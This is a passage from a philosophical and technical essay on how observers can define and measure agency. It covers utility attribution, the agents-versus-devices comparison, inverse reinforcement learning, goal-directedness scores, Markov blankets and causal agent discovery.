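The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has similarly argued, though informally, that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories of the world, for the same reason that Dennett's lectern maximises utility by staying put. The theorem makes this more precise by identifying which behaviours can be uniquely optimal and showing how the attributed beliefs change over time.

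As with Maurice's holidays, we can resist the trick by limiting what utilities may depend on, though the observer again has to supply the limit. If a thermostat's utility may depend only on the temperature of the room, switching the heat on and off in an arbitrary rhythm will usually not be optimal under any plausible beliefs about heating.

McGregor and colleagues don't think all interpretations are equally good. They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. They say their theory is missing Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. One way to add this idea is to prefer simpler interpretations, and the next section covers attempts to do so.

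They also point out that their attributions don't specify how a system represents its beliefs. In *Embodied Sensorimotor (Hyper)intensionality*, McGregor (2025) gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.9 that Athens is less than 1,900 km from Berlin, and 0.8 that Berlin is less than 500 km from Copenhagen. She should then have a credence of at least 0.7 that Athens is less than 2,500 km from Copenhagen, but she may have no idea until she puts the two distances together. Until then, a probability distribution over states of the world can't represent her beliefs, because Athens is less than 2,500 km from Copenhagen in every state where both her estimates are correct. We could instead assign credences to sentences and allow them to be inconsistent, but then it would be much less clear what she ought to do. An interpretation that required perfectly consistent credences would attribute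 to her a conclusion she hadn't reached.

### Agents with limited memory

Real systems are limited, so it may be fairer to compare them only with systems that have the same limits. Doing so changes both main results.

The absent-minded driver, a problem from game theory, is the standard example. In a simple version, a driver passes two junctions that look the same. To get home he must go straight on at the first and turn at the second, but he can't remember whether he has already passed a junction. If he always turns, or always goes straight on, he never gets home. If he goes straight on with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p is ½. His best policy is therefore to toss a coin at each junction, which gets him home a quarter of the time.

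Among drivers without memory, this random policy is uniquely optimal. The theorem about determinism doesn't apply to them, because the plan "straight on, then turn", which would always get the driver home, requires memory. In general, determinism and unique optimality coincide if the comparison includes all deterministic policies, but may not if it leaves some out.

The driver also can't update. Once he has gone straight on at the first junction, an observer who conditions on this will conclude that he should now turn. But he still tosses his coin, so his behaviour is no longer optimal. Even among memoryless policies, turning with a probability of 99 per cent would now be better. The belief that made his policy rational at the start therefore no longer does so once the observer updates it.

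McGregor and colleagues describe a deterministic machine that must first perform a special starting action and then copy each signal it receives. It has just enough memory states to copy every signal, but it must use one for the starting action, so it always copies one of the signals wrongly. This is the best overall plan for a machine of its size, but not the best way to continue once the machine has started. This mismatch can therefore arise without randomness.

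Optimality within a system's limits seems to me a more promising basis for a definition than unlimited optimality. A walker who can't remember whether she checked the forecast may do best with a fixed habit, and an observer can infer something about her limits as well as her goals from that habit. But the observer must now specify the system's limits. If they are so narrow that only the system itself satisfies them, it is uniquely optimal in any environment. The limits therefore need some independent justification, such as the number of internal states the system actually has.

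### Competence at many goals

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that a policy competent at a sufficiently wide range of goals encodes a model of its environment, which an observer can recover from the policy. This seems to mean that behaviour fixes the beliefs that an observer could choose almost freely in the earlier frameworks.

A small example shows how recovery is possible. Each time a robot pushes a door, the door opens with probability 0.3 and then closes again. An observer who doesn't know this probability gives the robot a choice of tasks. It can press a red button and then try to have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a green button and then try to have it open more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result. When k is 2, it presses green, because the door has a 0.62 probability of opening more than twice. When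 k is 3, it presses red, because the door has a 0.65 probability of opening at most three times.

The observer can place the probability between 0.2 and 0.4 just by seeing where the robot switches. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the robot would switch between 29 and 30, and the observer could place the probability between 0.29 and 0.31. A less competent robot would sometimes choose wrongly near the switching point, so the observer's estimate would be less exact.

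This is consistent with the triviality result because the two results hold different things fixed. McGregor and colleagues let the observer choose both the goal and the environment, so some pair always fits. In the robot's case, the observer sets the goals and knows that the robot is good at achieving them in the real environment, so only the probabilities are unknown. The range of goals also matters. If the robot's only task were to open the door once, it would keep pushing whether the probability was 0.3 or 0.8, and its behaviour would reveal almost nothing about that probability.

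The theorem therefore assumes much of what a definition of agency would have to explain. Someone has already identified the robot's actions and the states of its environment. The robot also accepts goals as inputs and changes its behaviour to suit them. Many candidates for agency can't do this in any obvious way. We can't instruct a bacterium to swim towards sugar at most three times in ten, and a thermostat accepts little besides a temperature setting. Failing to satisfy the theorem's conditions is not evidence that such a system lacks a model of the world.

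The recovered model may also differ from a belief in Lewis's sense. The observer infers the model from how the robot would respond to many tasks, and would recover the same probabilities from a look-up table with the same responses, like the one in Block's conversation machine.

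## Comparing agent and non-agent explanations of behaviour

An observer can describe nearly anything as an agent, so the useful question is when that description is better than the alternatives. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes this example from Dennett and proposes a way to calculate which description is better, by comparing how well two families of explanations predict a system's behaviour. A "device" explanation specifies directly which output follows which inputs, while an "agent" explanation specifies a goal and predicts the outputs that would serve it.

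### Devices and agents in a grid

The test world is a grid of squares with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A system moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. An observer has to judge from the system's path whether it is trying to reach a balloon or just reacting to what is in front of it.

A device in this world responds to the direction of its last move and to what lies in the next square in that direction, which may be a wall, a balloon of one of the four colours, or nothing. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such situations. A deterministic device always makes the same move in the same situation, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. The observer doesn't know which device is producing the path, so the observer uses a mixture, which is a weighted average of the predictions of all possible devices, including unreliable ones that don't always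 make the same move in the same situation. If the system has met a situation n times and made a certain move on k of those occasions, the mixture gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time.

Suppose the system circles a small square six times, so that it meets each of four situations six times and always makes the same move in each. The mixture gives the six moves in one situation a combined probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84. The whole path of 24 moves has a probability of 1/84⁴, or about 1 in 50 million. A system that chose every move at random would produce the same path with a probability of about 1 in 280 trillion.

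The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the observer works out the best move from every square. Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that the system makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They treat every error rate ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average over them. If there is always exactly one best move, a path of T moves with m mistakes has, for that goal, a probability of

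1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, m) × (1/3)ᵐ,

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose which m moves are mistakes, and the 1/3 is there because each mistake could have been any of three moves. A system that makes the best move 24 times in a row gets 1/25. With one mistake it gets 1/25 × 1/24 × 1/3 = 1/1,800. The four goals have equal weight, so the observer averages the probabilities that they give.

Finally, the observer gives the two mixtures equal prior probability and applies Bayes' theorem:

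P(agent | path) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability that the agent mixture gives to the path and D is the probability that the device mixture gives to it.

### What the paths showed

Orseau and colleagues report their results as negative log likelihoods, −ln D for devices and −ln G for agents. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

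| What the system does | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes a slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Follows walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, slightly |

For the system that goes straight to a balloon, the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the odds that it is an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The slow system takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36, but its gap is 11.49, which gives odds of about 98,000 to 1. We can be more certain that the slow system is an agent because its balloon is hard to reach by accident and its longer path provides more evidence. The odds measure how strong the evidence is that a system is an agent, not how much of an agent it is.

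Giving each of the 100 moves in the random run a probability of ¼ would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is better than either mixture. The calculation still gives a 92 per cent probability that the system is a device, because it assumes that one of the two mixtures is right.

In another run, the system heads for one balloon, changes course before reaching it, and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.49. If the agent mixture allows only one goal for the whole path, it scores 92.14, because much of the path is a mistake whichever balloon the observer picks as the goal. The odds are about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. But if the goal can change, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent mixture scores 30.30, and the odds are about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent.

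So the verdict on this path depends entirely on whether the observer allows for changes of goal. Allowing for them is reasonable because people often switch goals halfway. It also adds little to the score of a system that never switches, at most ln(t + 1) after t steps, or about 4.6 after 100 steps. But the observer has to assume that switches are rare. If the goal could change freely at every step, almost any path would consist of good moves towards one balloon or another.

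### The observer's assumptions

Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and they expect judgments of agency to depend on what the observer already knows. An observer who initially gave agency a 1 in 1,000 chance would conclude that the system that went straight to a balloon was about equally likely to be an agent or a device. Evidence from a longer path would soon outweigh that prior.

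The list of goals can distort the comparison more. A longer list gives each goal a lower prior probability. If the list had about 3,800 equally likely goals instead of four, and none of the new ones fitted the path, the agent explanation would lose its whole advantage in the same run. More evidence could restore that advantage, but it can't make up for a goal that is missing from the list. All four goals concern balloons, which is one reason the agent mixture predicts wall-following so badly. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one may be tempted to say the system "wants to avoid walls", but think it no longer seems like an agent once we describe it by the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They may be right, but the wall-following run doesn't test this claim because they didn't include a goal about walls.

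For a general version of the test, they consider every device and every goal that a computer program can describe, and weight each description of ℓ bits by 2^−ℓ, as AIXI does. McGregor and colleagues raise as a challenge to this approach the result that every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some goal and environment. The weighting partly answers this challenge, because a goal of doing exactly what the system does usually takes about as long to state as the behaviour itself, and so gives the agent explanation little advantage.

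However, an agent explanation also needs a planner, a procedure for working out which moves serve a goal. The agent mixture leaves the planner out of an agent's description length, while a device that plans must include one in its description. Suppose a planner takes 100 bits to write down. Then for every agent there is a device, consisting of the planner and the goal, whose description is only 100 bits longer. The odds in favour of agency can therefore never exceed 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, however long the system goes on behaving like an agent. If the observer counted the planner in the agent's description too, an agent would just be one more device, and the agent explanation could never be favoured.

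The choice of prior can also make agency too easy to establish. Orseau and colleagues consider a "speed prior", which gives less weight to descriptions that take a long time to compute. This penalizes devices that plan, and if agents aren't also penalized for planning, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by giving each goal a weight of, for example, 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the goal's description in bits. A 10-bit goal would then have a weight of about 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000. The method doesn't determine how large this penalty should be.

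The penalty could decide whether a thermostat counts as an agent. Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating it as a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They discuss this informally, without calculating a probability. They are more confident that the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is an agent. The network is entirely reactive and can play well without looking ahead. But a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. By this standard, though not by Fuchs's, even a look-up table could be an agent if its entries served a simple goal well enough.

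McGregor and colleagues regard mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two explanations of the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. That seems right for the thermostat, where both descriptions are accurate. In such cases, "the probability that it is an agent" is a misleading name for a comparison of how efficiently the two descriptions predict the system's behaviour.

### Separating what someone wants from how they plan

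To score an agent explanation, the observer has to work backwards from behaviour to goals, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The goal is a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Researchers usually assume the system they are watching is rational apart from random errors. People also make systematic errors, so it would be useful to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it.

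*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward function from how they pursue it. The paper defines a planner p as a function that turns any reward function R into a policy p(R). A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

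Their most troubling case involves only a change of sign. Suppose a walker sees the weather before she goes out, takes her umbrella when it is raining, and leaves it behind when it is dry. The rewards R below come from the original umbrella table.

| Weather | R if she takes it | R if she leaves it | −R if she takes it | −R if she leaves it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 8 | 0 | −8 | 0 | Takes it |
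| Dry | 8 | 10 | −8 | −10 | Leaves it |

A walker who maximises R takes the umbrella in the rain, because 8 is more than 0, and leaves it in dry weather, because 10 is more than 8. A walker who minimises −R does the same, because −8 is less than 0 and −10 is less than −8. The first walker wants to be comfortable and is good at getting what she wants, while the second wants to be uncomfortable and always does what most frustrates that desire. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R).

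In inverse reinforcement learning, a system that maximises a reward function R behaves the same in every environment as one that minimises −R, but the two need opposite kinds of help. If R rewards staying dry, a walker who minimises −R wants to get wet but carries an umbrella when it rains, so a friend who wanted to give her what she wants would hide it on wet days. Other ambiguities are less serious. Adding 5 to every reward changes nothing that matters, and researchers can rule out many wrong reward functions by watching a rational system in enough different environments.

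Choosing the simplest compatible pair does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding an instruction to apply p to R turns such a program into one that produces the person's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as the policy. One combines a planner that always produces the policy with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, much like the utilities of Dennett's lectern. The minimiser of −R is also about as simple as the maximiser of R, since their descriptions differ only in their signs.

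Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are, and the policy doesn't contain this information. For example, people disagree about whether the choices in Allais's problem are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument may fail if a person's brain does evaluate outcomes and then plan. The shortest program for her behaviour may then already contain a planner and a reward function, which the absurd pairs would have to contain too, so simplicity might favour the reasonable pair. It still wouldn't settle whether she maximises a reward or minimises its negative, because "choose the smallest" is as short an instruction as "choose the largest".

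To settle them, we need assumptions about rewards or planners that don't come from observing behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. If we assume people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the explanation that the walker seeks discomfort and never finds it. We could also rely on her saying that she hates getting wet, but only if we assume she tends to say what she means. Lewis's principle of charity serves a similar purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions because they often agree about one another's aims and mistakes.

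Looking inside the system may also help. In another example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and will lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice stays in. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to establish that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning, which is again a problem of interpretation.

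### Measuring goal-directedness

It may be easier to tell whether a system pursues a goal than which goal it pursues. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming they depend on a given utility function than by guessing at random.

Since an agent may be more or less competent, they consider every level of expected utility that the system could achieve. For each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little else about the system as possible. If Q is the set of these policies, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

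MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( ln q(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where the maximum is over all policies q in Q. The sum runs over the system's decisions, d is what it does, s is the information it can respond to, and n is the number of options. E stands for the average over what happens when the system follows π.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The policy in Q that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random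 scores 0.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. Under MEG, avoiding the cheese is as goal-directed as seeking it, so the measure doesn't require a choice between R and −R. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random.

MEG compares the agent explanation only with random guessing, whereas *Agents and Devices* also compares it with reactive rules. The thermostat gets the highest possible MEG with respect to room temperature if only one heating setting is best at each moment and the thermostat always chooses it. A reactive rule linking temperature to heating would predict its behaviour just as well, but that doesn't lower the score.

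If the utility function is unknown, the observer can choose some variables and find the highest MEG for any utility function that depends on them. The observer has to leave out the system's own actions, because including them gives every deterministic policy the top score. If the chosen variables omit whatever the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore regard a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there isn't one.

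"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests its measure, MEG, in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where a system has to reach a corner while a wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. The system's MEG falls towards 0 as its moves become more random. A second test keeps the system optimal but makes its task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. Its MEG for the real goal falls, because more policies now do well and success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But the highest MEG for any utility function stays high. The system goes to the nearest target squares, so an observer who didn't know the real goal would think it wanted to reach only those.

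MEG also depends on the system's real environment, not the one it believes it is in. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so its MEG for cheese is 0 whatever its policy. A mouse that searches every corner scores the same as one that wanders about. The tests by Virgo and colleagues, by contrast, allow a system to act on false beliefs.

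Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to distinguish a mouse that wants this piece of cheese from one that wants any cheese, or one that wants to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. This is a fair description of MEG, but the score isn't arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the variables, the possible utility functions and the environment will calculate the same number. Observers can still disagree about which variables to use, and the formula doesn't determine that choice.

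### Other measures, and what a high score is evidence of

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, have the observer specify how likely different rewards are instead of choosing a single utility function. They compare two ways of picking a policy. The first picks a reward function at random and then a near-optimal policy for it, while the second picks a policy at random. A policy that is ten times as likely to come from the first method as from the second scores 10. A policy of staying put everywhere tends to score low, because random rewards usually make it worth going somewhere else. When Xu and Rivera trained a program to tell the two sources of policies apart in 10,000 small random environments, whether a policy stayed put was the most useful clue. In a variant, they set most rewards near zero, which should favour policies that look further ahead.

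A low MEG can reflect either a weak interest in the goal or a lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate them by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A system scores 1 if it uses them fully, 0 if it performs at chance level, and below 0 if it does worse than chance. A system that is bad at measuring blocks may build a poor tower and still score 1 if it does its best. To use this measure, someone must set the task and assess the relevant abilities separately.

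Work from 2026 relies even less on a single formula. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines internal representations as well as behaviour, on the grounds that good behaviour is a weaker sign of good goals in more capable systems. *Defining AI Agents* describes a scale for purpose from 0 (purely reactive behaviour) to 4 (self-directed agency across different contexts).

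A critic can accept any of these scores and still say that goals are just a convenient way to talk about a mechanism. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. The strength of that evidence depends on which alternative explanations the agent description outperforms. The thermostat's MEG shows only that a goal predicts its behaviour better than chance, which wouldn't convince someone who thinks that agents need beliefs and desires. The evidence is stronger if the agent description outperforms device descriptions like those of Orseau and colleagues, provided that these include the best available mechanical explanations.

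## Drawing the boundary between agent and environment

To measure how well a mouse pursues cheese, an observer must already know which events are the mouse's moves and which just happen to it. The other tests also start with inputs and outputs that someone has already marked. If someone must recognise the agent before marking them, the tests can't explain what an agent is. Researchers have looked for the boundary in statistics, experiments on causes, and the way living things maintain themselves.

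### Markov blankets

Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in the 1980s as a tool for reasoning about many uncertain variables at once. If ψ stands for the states outside a system, λ for the states inside it and b for the states in between, then b is a Markov blanket when

p(ψ, λ | b) = p(ψ | b) · p(λ | b).

Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside, or about the outside by looking inside.

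Suppose it rains on half of all days. A sensor on the roof is wet on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry days. A pointer indoors moves to "rain" 90 per cent of the time when the sensor is wet and 10 per cent of the time when the sensor is dry.

| What the observer knows about the sensor | Chance that the pointer is at "rain" on a rainy day | The same chance on a dry day |
|---|---|---|
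| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| It is wet | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| It is dry | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The weather and the pointer are related, but once the observer knows the state of the sensor, neither gives any further information about the other. The sensor is therefore a Markov blanket between them.

The condition doesn't mention agents, so using it to find a boundary isn't circular, but too many boundaries satisfy it. The condition is symmetrical, so if the sensor separates the pointer from the rain, we could equally call the rain the inside. In a row of dominoes, every domino is a blanket between those before it and those after it. The blanket also depends on which variables the observer includes. If rain darkens the room and the pointer responds slightly to light, the sensor alone is no longer a blanket.

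### From a boundary to beliefs

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Markov blankets a much larger role in his free energy principle. He divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside can influence directly, and active states, which the inside can influence directly. In a 2013 paper, he argued that if a system has such a blanket and settles into a stable long-run pattern, its internal states will appear to encode beliefs about the outside and to update them by Bayes' theorem. If he was right, anything with a suitable boundary would at least appear to have credences.

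The argument uses a quantity called free energy:

F = −ln p(s, a, λ) + D,

where s stands for the sensory states and a for the active ones. The first term is high when the system is in a condition that is rare for it. D measures the gap between two probability distributions over external states: the one that the internal state stands for, and the one that Bayes' theorem gives. It is zero only when they are the same. Friston argued that the internal and active states change in a way that reduces F, and that D is therefore zero.

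Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found errors at several steps. One was that Friston and his colleagues used two different definitions of the blanket. The first requires that the inside and the outside don't influence each other directly, and the second that they are statistically independent given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues construct systems that satisfy each definition but not the other.

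The rain-counting dial from the earlier tests is a simpler example of this than theirs. Suppose the dial starts at 0 and records two rainy days and then a dry one, ending at position 1. The latest reading, "dry", would on its own support a credence of only 0.25 in "wet town", but the dial's position supports 0.75. The town influences the dial only through the sensor, but the dial fails the independence condition because its memory of past readings carries information about the town that the current reading doesn't.

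Biehl and colleagues note that if the independence condition holds, the internal states can't predict the outside any better than the blanket does. But beliefs are useful largely because they concern things the senses aren't currently showing. This seems to me a serious problem for anyone who wants to use independence to identify which systems have beliefs.

The step from boundary to beliefs also fails. The pointer has to stand for a single credence whenever it is at "rain". But it is sometimes at "rain" when the sensor is wet and the correct credence is 0.9, and sometimes when the sensor is dry and the correct credence is 0.1. No single credence is correct in both cases. Biehl and colleagues prove by counterexample that beliefs of the kind Friston's argument requires need not exist in the continuous systems he considered. Where they do exist, they can differ from the Bayesian answer by any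 amount. Changes in the internal state don't alter this difference, D, and Friston inferred from this that D is at its minimum, zero, but a constant D can be any size.

Some later versions of the theory assume more about how the states interact. Biehl and colleagues show that one set of these assumptions prevents the sensory states from directly influencing the internal ones, and the active states from directly influencing the outside, which makes it hard to see why they should be called "sensory" and "active". Other versions assign beliefs to the most likely internal state given the blanket, instead of the actual internal state. The counterexamples don't apply to these versions, but the most likely internal state can be calculated from the blanket alone, so it is unclear whether the inside of the system believes anything.

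Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that some of these criticisms are correct but that none confounds the principle. As part of their reply, they distinguish exact from approximate Bayesian inference. This helps with the pointer, since a credence of 0.82 in rain is the best available compromise when the pointer is at "rain". But an approximation has to be reasonably close, and the original argument doesn't limit how large the gap can be.

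### Stones and flames

The air around a stone affects the temperature inside it only through the stone's surface. If the surface counts as a Markov blanket, the inside of the stone might count as having beliefs about the weather. Friston argued in 2013 that a candle flame has no blanket, because gas leaving its surface almost instantly destroys any pattern among its molecules. But whether it has one depends on which variables we track. If we track individual molecules, those inside the flame soon end up outside it, but if we track the temperature at fixed points, a layer around the centre might still serve as a blanket.

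Critics can treat such results as a reason to reject the principle, while defenders can accept that it applies to nearly everything. The title of *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a comment on a critique of the principle's scope, alludes to this choice. In 2018, Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues accepted a version of the broad view, holding that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam perform "mere" active inference. Organisms, they held, perform "adaptive" active inference because they can change how they relate to their surroundings. The distinction is sensible, but having a blanket doesn't separate organisms from clocks, since the clocks have one too.

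Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, think the trouble comes from confusing a scientist's model with the world it describes. They call a blanket in the model a "Pearl blanket" and a supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket". When an observer adds room light to the model of the pointer, the Pearl blanket changes, but no physical boundary moves. They conclude that anyone who wants blankets to mark where a mind or an organism ends must add philosophical premises, and that the placement of the boundary then rests mostly on those premises.

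Some of their commentators go further. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Friston blankets don't mark the boundary between agent and environment even if we accept them, and *There is no "inference within a model"* argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether minds extend beyond the head. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) is more useful here. It suggests that the blanket may belong to the creature's own model, because a creature has to represent its own boundary to work out the consequences of its actions. Some boundaries would then be more than a convenience for scientists, but we would have to find a creature with a model before we could find its boundary.

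Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenge Bruineberg and colleagues' view of Markov blankets. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) treats the readings of Markov blankets as a continuum rather than two separate kinds. Even if the readings form a continuum, a boundary at the realist end still needs support from something besides the independence formula.

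### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Observing correlations doesn't show whether a system would do this. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. By this definition, neither the rock nor Dennett's lectern is an agent.

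Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left the rest of the time. The causal graph has three variables:

choice → position → cheese.

Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a second variable, called its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on the variables before it. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter can change the first two mechanisms and see whether the decision rule changes.

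| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right |

The mouse must have a chance to find out about each change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, the mouse's behaviour shows nothing. So the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese for many trials in a row, waits for the mouse to finish learning, and then records its new decision rule.

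The discovery procedure has four steps:

1. Change one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and draw an arrow to each mechanism that responds. The mouse's decision rule responds both to the ice and to where the cheese tends to be.
2. Break the link between position and cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse stands. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the graph, so there is no such link to break in its case.
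3. Break the link between choice and position, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square. The mouse stops responding to where the cheese tends to be, which shows that it had been responding because of what its choice could achieve.
4. Label the choice a decision and the cheese a utility, because the decision rule responds to the cheese for its own sake. Decisions and utilities that are linked in this way belong to one agent.

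McGregor and colleagues proved that an observer can always invent an environment in which a system's behaviour is optimal. Kenton and colleagues improve on the earlier tests by requiring the observer to change the real environment and see whether the system's behaviour changes in response. They also criticise *Agents and Devices* for considering only what a system actually does, which could lead an observer to mistake the rock for an agent.

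The procedure doesn't require knowing in advance which variable is the decision. However, the proof that it finds the right graph assumes that the system's agents maximise expected utility, that they don't change their decision rules without a reason, and that only decisions respond in the way step 4 tests for. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure can pick out the agents in a system where these assumptions hold. It doesn't prove that everything the procedure identifies as an agent is one, and Kenton and colleagues warn that the procedure can produce false positives when the assumptions fail.

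The procedure can also draw the line between two agents in the wrong place. If a person and a robot share the same utility, it counts them as one agent. QBists might welcome this result for a research team, but Kenton and colleagues regard it as a mistake and hope to correct it.

### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose someone replaces McCarthy's heater with a cooler but leaves his thermostat as it is. When the room falls to 19 degrees, the thermostat switches the cooler on. The room gets colder, and the cooler stays on. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

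But if the thermostat's designers had known about the cooler, they would have built it to switch on when the room was too hot. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the combined system is an agent. Kenton and colleagues think this is informative, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

Natural selection can play the same role as the designers. If the trees in a wood become darker, a population of moths may become darker over many generations, because birds eat the moths they can see. If the birds started to hunt by smell, the moths' colour would stop following the colour of the bark. The population seems to pass the test, though no individual moth changes colour. A euglena whose response to light is fixed would fail the test on its own but might pass as part of its lineage.

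We therefore can't apply the test until we decide how long to wait and which history to include. A person who learns within minutes that a light switch now works upside down passes on her own. The thermostat and its designers count as an agent under the definition if we draw the boundary around them together, but the thermostat doesn't if we draw the boundary around it alone. This is different from saying that the designers are the agents and the thermostat is their tool.

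### Whether causes presuppose agents

"Discovering Agents" defines agents in terms of causation, whereas the philosophers Huw Price and Peter Menzies proposed in 1993 defining causation in terms of agents. On their account, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They thought we learn what "bringing about" means by acting. For example, a child who knocks over a cup has experienced bringing something about before she has any theory of causes.

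If both definitions are right, an agent is something that would respond to a change in what its actions cause, and an action causes whatever a free agent could bring about by taking it. The definition of an agent is then circular, because it depends on causation, which is defined in terms of agents. However, the free agent could be the experimenter rather than the mouse. An experimenter who takes her own agency for granted could therefore still find out whether the mouse is an agent, though she would not have explained what makes either of them an agent.

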